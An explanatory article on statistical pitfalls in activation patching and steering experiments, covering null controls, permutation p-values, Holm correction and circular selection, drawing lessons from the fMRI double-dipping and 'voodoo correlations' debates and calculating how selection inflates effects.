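# Null controls and circularity in activation patching and steering experiments

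## What do patching and steering experiments measure, and what is a null control?

Activation patching and activation steering are techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. In both, a researcher runs a language model on some text, changes the numbers at one place inside it during the computation, and looks at what happens to the output. If overwriting one component flips the model's answer, the researcher concludes that the component helps to produce that answer. If adding a certain vector makes the model flatter its users more, the researcher concludes that the vector represents flattery.

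Neither conclusion follows from the change alone, because almost any large enough disturbance of a network changes its output. We also need to know how large a change the same procedure would produce if the claim were false. A null control measures this by repeating the experiment without the supposed cause, for example with a random vector of the same length in place of the steering vector, or a randomly chosen component in place of the suspected one.

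### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second part, the MLP, processes each token's vector separately. An activation is any vector the model computes, such as the residual stream at one layer or the output of one head.

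After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The tokens' probabilities depend only on the differences between their logits. If one token's logit is *d* higher than another's, the first token is *e^d* times as probable as the second.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide.

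### A patching experiment

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across more than 100,000 such sentences, the right name had a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit (a subset of components that carries out a task) of 26 attention heads.

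A basic patching experiment on this task goes as follows.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence above, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary". The right answer is now "John".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single head, with the saved one from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes as usual.
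4. The researcher compares the logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's, across the three runs.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for a software library, does this with eight sentences. The average logit difference is 3.55 in the clean run and −3.55 in the corrupted run. To make results easy to read, researchers usually rescale them, in the form that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out:

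$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If patching a head moved the logit difference from −3.55 to −1.42, its score would be 2.13/7.10, or 0.30. The notebook repeats the patch for each of the 144 heads in turn, and only a few stand out.

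The eight sentences come in pairs with the roles of the names swapped, so that averaging over the pairs cancels the model's bias toward one name. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that GPT-2 small favours "John" by about one logit whatever the sentence, which is a third of the typical effect.

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the two tests can give different results. If a behaviour needs both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, but corrupting A alone does not break it. Wang and colleagues found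 this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over copying the name when the usual heads are disabled.

The logit difference has the advantage that anything raising both names' logits equally cancels out. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the corrupted model strongly favours "John", so a patch that simply damages the model will weaken that preference and look like a step towards "Mary". With the notebook's numbers, a patch that wiped out every preference between the two names would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.5, as if it had restored half of the behaviour, even though it carried no information about Mary. Checking each name's logit separately helps to catch this, as does a null control.

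### A steering experiment

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations instead of replacing them. The standard method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced and tested on Meta's Llama 2 Chat models.

The raw material is a set of two-option questions about some behaviour. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, one question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. Each question yields two texts that are identical except for the final answer letter: one ends with the letter that shows the behaviour, the other with its opposite. The researcher runs the model on both, records the residual stream at the answer letter, and averages the differences over the whole set:

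$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\left[a_L(p,c^+) - a_L(p,c^-)\right]$$

Here *D* is the set of questions, *p* is a question, *c⁺* and *c⁻* are the two answers, and *a_L* is the activation at layer *L*. Researchers hope that everything the two texts share cancels out, leaving the behaviour. To steer, they add α*v_L* to the residual stream at layer *L*, at every token after the user's prompt. The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction.

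The experimenter still has to choose the layer and the coefficient. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with coefficients of +1 and −1 to find where the effect was largest, which was around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the coefficients modest because larger ones made the model's writing worse.

They scored each behaviour on 50 further questions, as the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. When they steered the 13-billion-parameter model at layer 13, the corrigibility score rose from 0.57 without steering to 0.83 with a coefficient of +1, and fell to 0.45 with −1. Adding the sycophancy vector should have raised the sycophancy score but slightly lowered it, from 0.63 to 0.60. Free-form answers have no letter to score, so GPT-4 rated how strongly each one showed the behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10.

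### From a null control to a p-value

The rise from 0.57 to 0.83 is relative to an unmodified model, so other vectors might raise the score as much. A null hypothesis is a precise version of this possibility, for example that the corrigibility vector raises the score no more than a random vector of the same length would. One such random vector is a null control for this hypothesis. A rule for producing many of them is a null family, and the spread of their effects is the null distribution, the range of results to expect if the null hypothesis is true.

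Shuffling labels is another way to get a null control. In a permutation test, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels in the data and reruns the analysis many times. For CAA, this could mean tossing a coin for each question to decide which answer counts as positive, then rebuilding the vector and steering with it. The shuffled vectors come from the same texts and procedure, but the labels no longer track the behaviour.

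The p-value is the probability of an effect at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. With *B* independent draws from the null family, it is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null draws at least as large as the observed effect}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a researcher tries 99 random vectors, and 3 of them raise the corrigibility score by at least as much as the real one. Then p = (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. If none did, p would be 0.01.

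*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why one is added to both the numerator and the denominator. If the null hypothesis is true, the real vector is another draw from the same pool and is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so its chance of ranking in the top four is exactly 4 in 100. Dividing 3 by 99 leaves the real vector out of the count and makes the p-value too small. With 20 draws and the usual 5% threshold, leaving out the added ones produces a false positive rate of 2 in 21, or 9.5%.

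The formula also means that no p-value can fall below 1/(*B* + 1). Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran CAA on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared each of 109 steering settings with three null families. The real vectors shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the controls produced shifts near zero. Each family had only 20 draws per setting, so the smallest possible p-value for any one setting was 1/21, or 0.048. Raj therefore treated the setting-by-setting comparisons as descriptive rather than as significance tests.

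A small p-value means that this particular null family rarely produces an effect so large. A different family might do so easily.

### Many tests at once

A sweep over 144 heads is 144 tests, so at the 5% level about seven heads would pass even if none had anything to do with the task. Naive p-values make this worse because they can be exactly zero. In Phipson and Smyth's example, 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 permutations each, and around 30 get a p-value of zero by luck. No correction can remove them, because zero is below every threshold.

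Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gave a correction that limits the chance of any false positive across the whole set. The researcher sorts the *n* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*n*, the next with 0.05/(*n* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For example, if four steering vectors have p-values of 0.004, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the first three thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167 and 0.025. The vectors with 0.004 and 0.01 pass, the one with 0.03 fails, and the one with 0.04 therefore fails too, although it would have passed as a lone test.

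### The choices behind a reported number

Holm's method corrects only for the tests that a researcher counts, and a good deal of trying-out usually comes before the counting starts.

| Choice | In patching | In steering |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Which heads, MLPs or token positions to overwrite | Which token positions to add the vector to |
| Layer | Where to patch | Where to extract the vector and where to add it |
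| Strength | How many components to patch together | The size and sign of the coefficient |
| Prompts | Which sentences, and how to corrupt them | Which pairs build the vector, and which questions test it |
| Metric | Logit difference, probability or accuracy | Probability of the matching answer, or a rating of free text |

These choices change results. Zhang and Nanda corrupted factual prompts in two ways, by adding random noise to the subject's tokens and by replacing the subject with a similar one. Noise gave a clear peak of importance around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. With replacement the peak was no longer salient. On the task with the two names, the two methods picked out different sets of heads. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026)

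A call for shared reviewing guidelines likewise warns that the choice of metric can change the apparent ranking of components by importance, and recommends running a method on null baselines as a check.

Heimersheim and Nanda divide patching work into two modes. Exploratory patching sweeps over components one at a time to generate hypotheses. Confirmatory patching tests a finished hypothesis about a circuit by patching many components together over a wide range of prompts and checking whether the model behaves as predicted. Their distinction does not itself require new prompts for confirmation, but *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of vision-language models, adds that requirement. It patches all 1,152 heads individually on one set of prompt pairs, uses a validation set to try patching different numbers of the top-ranked heads together, and then tests the chosen group once on held-out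 pairs. The control is the same number of randomly chosen heads.

### Three separate faults

Circular selection means using the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Brain-imaging researchers call this error double dipping. For example, a researcher might test 144 heads on eight sentences and report the best head's score on those same sentences. That head ranks first partly because it matters and partly because those sentences happened to inflate its score. Panickssery and colleagues built their vectors from separate questions, but they chose the layer using the same test questions on which they reported effects. The resulting bias is probably limited, since the best layers were similar for all seven behaviours. Raj avoided the problem by using three separate sets of questions to build vectors, choose settings and test them.

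Testing on new data does not fix a weak baseline. A patch that merely damages the model can score 0.5 on new sentences as reliably as on old ones, and comparing it with no patch won't show that the score comes from damage. Detecting this requires a control that matches the real intervention in everything except the supposed cause. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two such controls for patching. One copies activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, and the other patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. The study attributes an effect to the circuit only if the real patch outperforms both controls.

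An experiment can use held-out data and strong controls and still support less than its author claims. Swapping "John" for "Mary" in a patching experiment reveals components that track which name is which, but not those that detect that a name should come next, because both sentences call for a name. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that patching one site at a time does not, in general, establish what happens when several sites change together. Steering results can also fail to carry over from one task format to another. Raj's hallucination vectors worked in both directions on multiple-choice questions, but in free-form answers the average hallucination rating, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. The multiple-choice result was sound, but it did not support a claim about how the model writes.

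## What did brain imaging learn about selecting and testing on the same data?

In 2009, brain imaging researchers began a public argument about circular selection. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a rough sign of neural activity, while a person does a task. Each image consists of 40,000 to 500,000 small cubes called voxels, and the scanner takes a new image every two or three seconds. That is too many voxels to discuss separately, so researchers choose a group of them, called a region of interest, and study its average. They may define the region by anatomy, for example as the whole amygdala, or they may pick the voxels that responded most strongly. Circular selection is the mistake of picking voxels by their responses and then using the same scans to report how strongly those voxels responded.

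Patching has the same selection problem as these studies, even though it intervenes in a model and they only observe the brain. The problem is the same because any measured effect is partly noise, which comes from the scanner in brain imaging and from the choice of prompts in patching.

### Decoding a task from random numbers

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, argued that double dipping, or using the same data for selection and testing, is an error whenever the result would depend on the selection criterion even if the null hypothesis were true. Selecting for one property and testing an unrelated one is therefore fine. A researcher could select voxels with a high average response to stimuli A and B, then test whether they respond more to A than to B. Even this can fail, for example if A has many more trials than B, because B's noisier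 average has more influence on which voxels are selected.

The paper shows how bad the error can be using scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task, people judged whether each object was animate, and in the other, whether it was pleasant. The analysis tested whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, reveals the kind of object and the kind of judgement.

1. Using all the scanning runs, the researchers kept every voxel that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001.
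2. They set aside the odd-numbered runs for training and the even-numbered runs for testing.
3. They averaged the activity pattern for each condition in each half.
4. They took two conditions at a time and matched each test pattern to the training pattern it correlated with more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

They then ran the same analysis on numbers from a random generator, and repeated everything with voxels chosen from independent data.

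| What the analysis decoded | Voxels chosen using all runs | Voxels chosen using independent data |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object, from brain scans | Above 90% | About 75% |
| Kind of judgement, from brain scans | Above 90% | Chance |
| Either one, from random numbers | Above 90% | Chance |

The test runs did not provide an independent test, because step 1 had already used them to select voxels. That step kept voxels whose noise happened to line up with the conditions in the same way in both the training and test runs. As a result, a real effect, an absent one and pure noise all produced about the same score. A patching experiment would have the same flaw if researchers ranked heads on all the prompts before setting some aside for testing.

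The second demonstration is subtler, because the selection step is correct. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain with one active block of 100 voxels, which responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the block by comparing A with D, correcting properly for the number of voxels tested. Then they used the same data to compare A with B inside that region. The true difference was zero, but a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time produced false positives in 20 of 100 simulations. The error came from voxels at the edge of the region, which were included only if noise had raised their response to A.

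To see how common such analyses were, they read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 papers, or 42%, and another 14% gave too little detail to judge. A paper counted even if its main claim didn't depend on the circular analysis, so the 42% is not an estimate of how many papers were wrong. Nobody could tell how large the distortions were without redoing the work. They argued, plausibly, that the practice persisted because circularity makes results look cleaner and closer to the hypothesis, which helps to get them published.

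### The "voodoo correlations"

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) examined studies that measured a trait and brain activity in the same people and correlated the two. The article first circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". One such study, with 13 people, reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and a brain response to angry speech.

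They argued that these numbers were too high to be believable. A measure's reliability is, roughly, how well it agrees with itself when someone takes it twice, and unreliable measures weaken any correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

Personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and voxel measurements rarely exceed about 0.7. So even if the trait and the brain activity were perfectly related, the expected correlation between their measurements would be only about 0.74. Yet many of the 274 significant correlations that Vul and colleagues collected from 55 articles were higher.

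The articles seldom explained how the voxels were chosen, so Vul and colleagues emailed the authors to ask and received replies about 53 articles. For 28 of these, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the trait, kept the voxels where the correlation was high, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Most of the implausibly high values came from these 28 articles.

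Vul and colleagues showed by simulation that this procedure can produce convincing scatterplots when there is no effect. They generated 1,000 experiments, each with 10 people, 10,000 voxels and one behavioural score, all independent noise. At a threshold of p < 0.01, about 100 voxels in each experiment pass by chance. Averaging those voxels raises the correlation further, because their unrelated noise cancels out while the part that happens to track the score remains. In a joke version of the analysis, they searched 3,315 stocks for ones that correlated with the temperature on an Alaskan island over ten trading days, and found a set with an average correlation of −0.87.

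Circular selection can also create false differences between groups. One study of jealousy found that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while activity in an area of the temporal lobe correlated at 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. These differences are not strong evidence that men and women process jealousy in different places, because the researchers picked the insula location for its correlation with jealousy in men and the temporal one for its correlation in women. Selection favored only the high correlation in each pair, so random data could have produced the same pattern. A patching study risks the same false contrast if it picks heads for their effect on one task and then uses the same prompts to report that they matter more for that task than for another.

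Vul and colleagues proposed two remedies. Researchers can define the region without looking at the behavioural scores, or they can choose voxels using half of the scanning runs and measure the correlation in the other half.

### Finding an effect and measuring its size

Several replies appeared in the same journal issue. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) argued that the criticised studies ran one test, not two. On this view, the whole-brain search is a valid test for where a correlation exists, and the correlation reported afterwards only describes what the search found. In their simulation, studies with typical sample sizes rarely produced large correlations when there was no true effect. They accepted that the reported correlations were too high, but estimated the average excess at only 0.12.

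Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, gave a statistical argument for the same defence. A valid correction for the number of voxels can hold the chance of any false positive in the whole brain to 5%. If a study used one, they argued, we can have 95% confidence that every voxel it reports is a true positive, so a simulation of pure noise is irrelevant. They added that the reliability ceiling applies to the true correlation in the population, while the correlation in a small sample can be well above it. With 25 people, they said, an observed correlation of 0.9 is entirely consistent with a true correlation of 0.7.

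That last example is too generous because it relies on a rough error formula. Fisher's transformation, a standard method that they mention in a footnote, gives a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.96 around an observed correlation of 0.9. But their general point holds, especially for a correlation picked as the largest of thousands.

The two sides were largely defending different claims. A corrected search can support the claim that activity in a region is related to jealousy, but the same search inflates the estimated size of the correlation, such as 0.88. Vul and colleagues agreed that detection is valid in principle if the correction is done properly, though they doubted that some of the published corrections were. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager's 0.12 may well understate the inflation, because the independent correlations in the literature had also been selected for size. With such small samples,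 correlations much below 0.5 would often have failed to reach significance, and studies without significant results are harder to publish.

A year later, five researchers from both camps jointly wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010). Each answered fourteen questions in 100 words or less, and they then listed the points they agreed on, including that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size and that statistical inference from a circular analysis is never acceptable. They judged slight distortions to be common and severe errors less common.

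Brain imaging researchers disagreed about whether a paper should ever report a circular estimate. Kriegeskorte and Vul said no. Nichols would allow it if the paper labels the estimate as circular and has detected the effect by a valid test. Poldrack generally wanted a non-circular estimate alongside it, and pointed to his work with Mumford as an example. Nichols also objected that "life is too short and research budgets too limited" to scan one group to find an effect and another to measure it. This objection is serious when each data point is a person in a scanner, but much weaker for language models, where another thousand prompts usually cost little.

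The researchers also had to decide what makes new data independent, and they agreed that it depends on the claim. Separate runs from the same people are enough to support a claim about those people, but a claim about people in general requires data from different people. In patching and steering, new sentences from the same template are like new runs from the same person. Testing on them can show that a head matters for that template, but a claim about indirect objects or flattery in general requires other kinds of prompts.

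### Small samples

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but thought Vul and colleagues had misidentified the cause. Independent analysis cannot fully correct the inflation, because choosing results for their significance is also a form of selection.

Suppose a researcher defines ten brain regions in advance by anatomy, and activity in each has a true correlation of 0.4 with some trait. If the researcher tests 20 people with a corrected threshold of p < 0.005, the statistical power, or chance of detecting a true effect, is only 13% per region, so on average one or two of the ten come out significant. A correlation must reach 0.6 to pass this threshold, and in Yarkoni's simulation those that passed averaged 0.69. Reporting all ten correlations, significant or not, would avoid this bias. Most of the inflation appears when the researcher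 discusses only the significant ones.

Two studies from one research group fit this pattern. With 14 people, the group found correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 between a personality trait and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex during a memory task. When the group repeated the work with 53 people, the effect was still there, but the correlation was −0.28. The three studies that Vul and colleagues used as their opening examples were about as small as the first, with 13, 16 and 15 people according to training slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). NIMH also notes that at these sizes a correlation must exceed 0.5 to reach significance even in a test of a single voxel.

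Low power also makes effects look more localised than they are. Yarkoni imagines that neuroticism correlates at 0.3 with activity in half of the brain. With a sample of 20 people, researchers would probably detect only a couple of small regions, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.80, and conclude that the link is very strong and highly selective. Similarly, a patching sweep over few prompts with a strict threshold could make many heads with small effects look like a compact circuit of a few strong ones.

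Small samples were also a problem outside studies of personality. Button and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the median power in neuroscience was 0.21, according to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues, 2022). At that power, studies miss about four out of five true effects and tend to overestimate those that reach significance. Makin and colleagues checked their own laboratory's 40 projects, which used electrodes on the scalp to measure how the brain responds to visual symmetry. They needed 38 people for an 80% chance of detecting a response of half a microvolt, which was at the low end of their results. Their median sample was 24, which gave them a 60% chance. Their published responses averaged 1.14 microvolts and their unpublished ones 0.80, though differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap.

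Lindquist, who co-wrote the joint article, described how the problem perpetuates itself. A researcher who plans the next study around an inflated effect will recruit too few people, so that study will also have low power.

### The dead salmon

The best-known null control in brain imaging also dates from 2009, when Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead Atlantic salmon during a "mentalising" task, in which a subject works out what other people think or feel. According to *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019), the analysis identified a significant number of active voxels in the fish without a correction for multiple comparisons, but none with standard corrections.

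Even at a threshold of 0.001, about 100 out of 100,000 voxels will pass by chance. The salmon study made this clear because nobody could argue that the activity might be real. It demonstrated the problem with uncorrected testing rather than circular analysis, although each makes the other worse. A plot of the salmon's active voxels would have shown strong responses, because the voxels were selected for responding strongly. Critics of interpretability research later used the salmon study in an argument about neural networks.

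A less famous control did test for circularity. Vul and Pashler (2012) recall that researchers had reported a variety of stable preferences among the voxels of a brain region. Baker and colleagues ran the same analysis on voxels from the nasal cavity, which contain no neurons, and found a similar variety. The method would therefore have produced this result whether or not the preferences were real. This control is a stronger check than comparing a result with zero, because it shows what the whole procedure yields when there is nothing to find.

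### Measuring what chance looks like

Decoding studies often compared their accuracy with a nominal chance level, such as 50% for two options. That level is only the average accuracy of guessing over many trials. Someone who guesses on 20 trials gets 14 or more right about 6% of the time, so an accuracy of 70% is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. Guessing would almost never reach 70% on 200 trials. Researchers therefore need both the average and the spread of results under the null hypothesis.

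A formula can give the spread in simple cases like this one. Real analyses reuse data across several rounds of training and testing, average over people, and choose voxels along the way, and each of these steps can shift or widen the null distribution. A permutation test accounts for these effects because every shuffled data set goes through the same steps as the real one. In the joint article, Poldrack recommended this kind of exercise, where the researcher deliberately makes the null hypothesis true, for checking any proposed method.

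Researchers have to shuffle the labels before the selection step. In the decoding example with random numbers, suppose a researcher chose voxels with the real labels and shuffled the labels only afterwards. The shuffled runs would score around 50%, and the real score of over 90% would look like overwhelming evidence of an effect. If the researcher instead chose new voxels after every shuffle, the shuffled runs would also score around 90% and the apparent effect would vanish. Likewise, if researchers search over layers and coefficients for the real steering vector, they have to run the same search for each null vector. Otherwise, the comparison favors the real one.

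Shuffled or simulated data may lack some structure that real data have. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson addressed this in *Cluster failure* (2016) by using scans of people at rest. The scans contained the noise of real brains and scanners, but the people had done no task, so any response to an imaginary task was a false positive. Eklund and colleagues found that common methods for judging whether a cluster of neighbouring voxels is significant produced too many false positives. Makin and Orban de Xivry cite this work when they warn that applying some correction may not be enough.

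This weakens part of the 2009 defence, because a corrected search detects effects validly only if the correction works. Vul and colleagues had raised doubts about cluster methods in particular. Nichols, who had argued for corrected inference in the original debate, was one of three researchers who showed that some widely used corrections were inadequate.

### Selecting the analysis instead of the voxels

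Fiedler (2011) argued that the voxel selection criticized in the voodoo debate was one symptom of a wider problem, since researchers also choose stimuli, tasks and outcome measures that make effects larger.

Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, measured how much results can vary with the choice of analysis alone. He took data from 13 people who had to stop themselves from making a movement, and analyzed it in 6,912 ways by combining two to four common options for each of ten steps, such as how much to smooth the images. Many of the analyses agreed on a few areas, but the point of strongest activation could fall in any of 69 of the brain's 128 mapped regions, depending on the analysis. An earlier survey had found that methods also vary in practice, with 207 different combinations across 241 published studies.

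Later, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one data set. *The Failure of Blobology* (Hanson, 2022) reports that the share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6% to 84% across the hypotheses. Hanson thinks people have made too much of the disagreement. When only 6% answer yes, nearly all the teams agree, and he calculates that agreement rises to 80% if matching negative answers also count. Even so, for five of the nine hypotheses, between a fifth and two fifths of the teams reported an effect that the others did not, so a researcher would have ample opportunity to try several analyses and report the most favourable.

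### Did practice change?

Researchers now have standard ways to avoid circular selection, and some use them routinely. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a study of how people respond to changing conditions, uses a leave-one-out method. The researchers define the region for each person from everyone else's data, then measure the effect in that person. This keeps the choice of region independent of the measurement without requiring a second group.

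A committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping has also warned against double dipping in its guidance. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of autobiographical memory, cites that warning as a reason for analysing connections across the whole brain instead of only between the most active regions. Hardly any of the regions where activity rose most appeared in the resulting networks, so starting from those regions would have produced very different results.

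Other papers still use the kind of threshold that the salmon study discredited. In *Prejudice Formation in Childhood*, the researchers searched the whole brain at p < 0.01 without correction, requiring only that 20 neighbouring voxels pass together. They call the analysis exploratory and warn that it raises the risk of false positives, the sort of labelling the joint article recommended, but they still report the regions as findings.

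These are single cases and cannot show how common each practice is. Makin and Orban de Xivry included both circular analysis and uncorrected comparisons in their 2019 list of ten common statistical mistakes, and observed that such errors continue to appear although all of them are well known. Scientifically Sound's *Double dipping in science* (2019), a blog post about Button's letter on the subject, still took its figures for how common the error was from the survey of papers from 2008.

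Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that a different kind of circular reasoning affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks over a decade. He means studies that present existing knowledge as a new discovery because they never test the new explanation against a model that already includes the known facts. Held-out data would not catch this, since a redundant explanation can also predict new data well. His remedy is a stronger comparison model.

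## How much does selection inflate a patching or steering effect?

Circular selection should inflate effects less in GPT-2 small than in brain imaging, because the model has far fewer heads than a scan has voxels and running a prompt costs far less than scanning a person. We can calculate the inflation by assuming there is no real effect, so that any apparent effect is inflation. With enough prompts, picking the best head inflates its effect only slightly. But testing a steering vector on the examples used to build it can produce a very large effect from noise alone.

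### Picking the best of 144 heads

Suppose that no head has any effect on average, but patching a head still moves the logit difference up on some prompts and down on others, with a standard deviation σ of 1 logit. Each head's measured effect, averaged over *n* prompts, is then a random number centred on zero, with a standard error (the typical size of its error) of σ/√*n*. With 50 prompts, that is 0.14 logits.

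A single head would land more than 2.6 standard errors above zero less than once in 200 sweeps, but the best of 144 heads does so about half the time. If the heads' errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that all 144 stay below *z* standard errors is Φ(*z*)¹⁴⁴, where Φ(*z*) is the chance that one head does. This equals one half at *z* = 2.59, and the average for the top head is slightly higher:

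$$E[\text{top effect}] \approx 2.63\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Prompts | Standard error (logits) | Apparent effect of the top head (logits) | As a patching score, with a 7.10-logit gap between clean and corrupted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The number of heads affects the inflation much less than the number of prompts does. Sweeping over 1,152 heads, as in the vision-language study described earlier, raises the multiplier only from 2.63 to about 3.3. Increasing the number of prompts from 50 to 1,000 divides the inflation by 4.5.

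This calculation probably overstates the problem for the top head in a real sweep. Researchers patch every head on the same prompts, so the errors tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the expected maximum. More importantly, some heads have real effects. A head that truly moves the logit difference by 2 logits will rank first in a 50-prompt sweep almost regardless of the noise, so picking it adds almost no bias. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) show this with simulations in *Inference conditional on selection*. They computed ordinary 90% confidence intervals for whichever candidate scored highest. The interval contained that candidate's true value less than 1% of the time when there were no true effects, 78% of the time with medium effects, and 89% of the time with strong effects.

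Inflation is worse for groups of heads. On 50 prompts, the ten best of 144 useless heads would each appear to have an effect of about 0.27 logits. If these effects add up when the researcher patches the heads together, the group would appear to move the logit difference by 2.7 logits, a patching score of 0.38, but would have no effect on new prompts. Even a group selected on 1,000 prompts would appear to contribute 0.6 logits. So a circuit's weaker heads can easily be selected because of noise, but its strongest heads usually aren't. If a researcher keeps every head above 0.2 logits, about 11 of 144 useless heads will pass on 50 prompts, and almost certainly none on 1,000.

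Noise can also change which parts a circuit contains without changing how well it works. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five open Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the tokens in the prompts were and repeated each extraction three times. The selected connections differed between repeats, but the circuits did the same job. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. A held-out test can therefore confirm that a circuit works without confirming that each of its connections belongs there. To check the connections, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping only those that most runs select.

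### Testing a direction on the examples that built it

Researchers often test a steering vector by how well it separates positive from negative examples. They project each pair's activation difference onto the vector, which measures how far the difference points in the vector's direction. If the vector was built from these same pairs, the separation will be perfect even when the activations are noise.

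Suppose there are *n* pairs, and each difference δ*ᵢ* consists of *d* independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The vector *v* is the average of the differences. The average projection onto it is then exactly the length of *v*:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}=\frac{v\cdot v}{\|v\|}=\|v\|\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The last step holds because each of the *d* coordinates of *v* is an average of *n* random numbers and has a variance of σ²/*n*, so the squared length of *v* is about *d*σ²/*n*. For 100 pairs and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, the original pairs' average projection is 6.4σ, and all 100 projections would almost certainly be positive. A new pair's projection has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative.

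This happens because each difference makes up one hundredth of *v*, so comparing it with *v* partly compares it with itself. Unrelated random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this small overlap outweighs the contribution of the other ninety-nine differences.

Adding data helps, but *n* now has to be large compared with *d*. Raj built each vector from 204 to 900 pairs, depending on the behaviour, and three of the four models had residual streams 4,096 wide. At that width, pure noise would give projections of 4.5σ with 204 pairs and 2.1σ with 900. Reducing this to 0.1σ would take about 400,000 pairs.

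Real activations show less inflation because most of their variation lies along relatively few directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the separate directions of variation, the effective number of dimensions is

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

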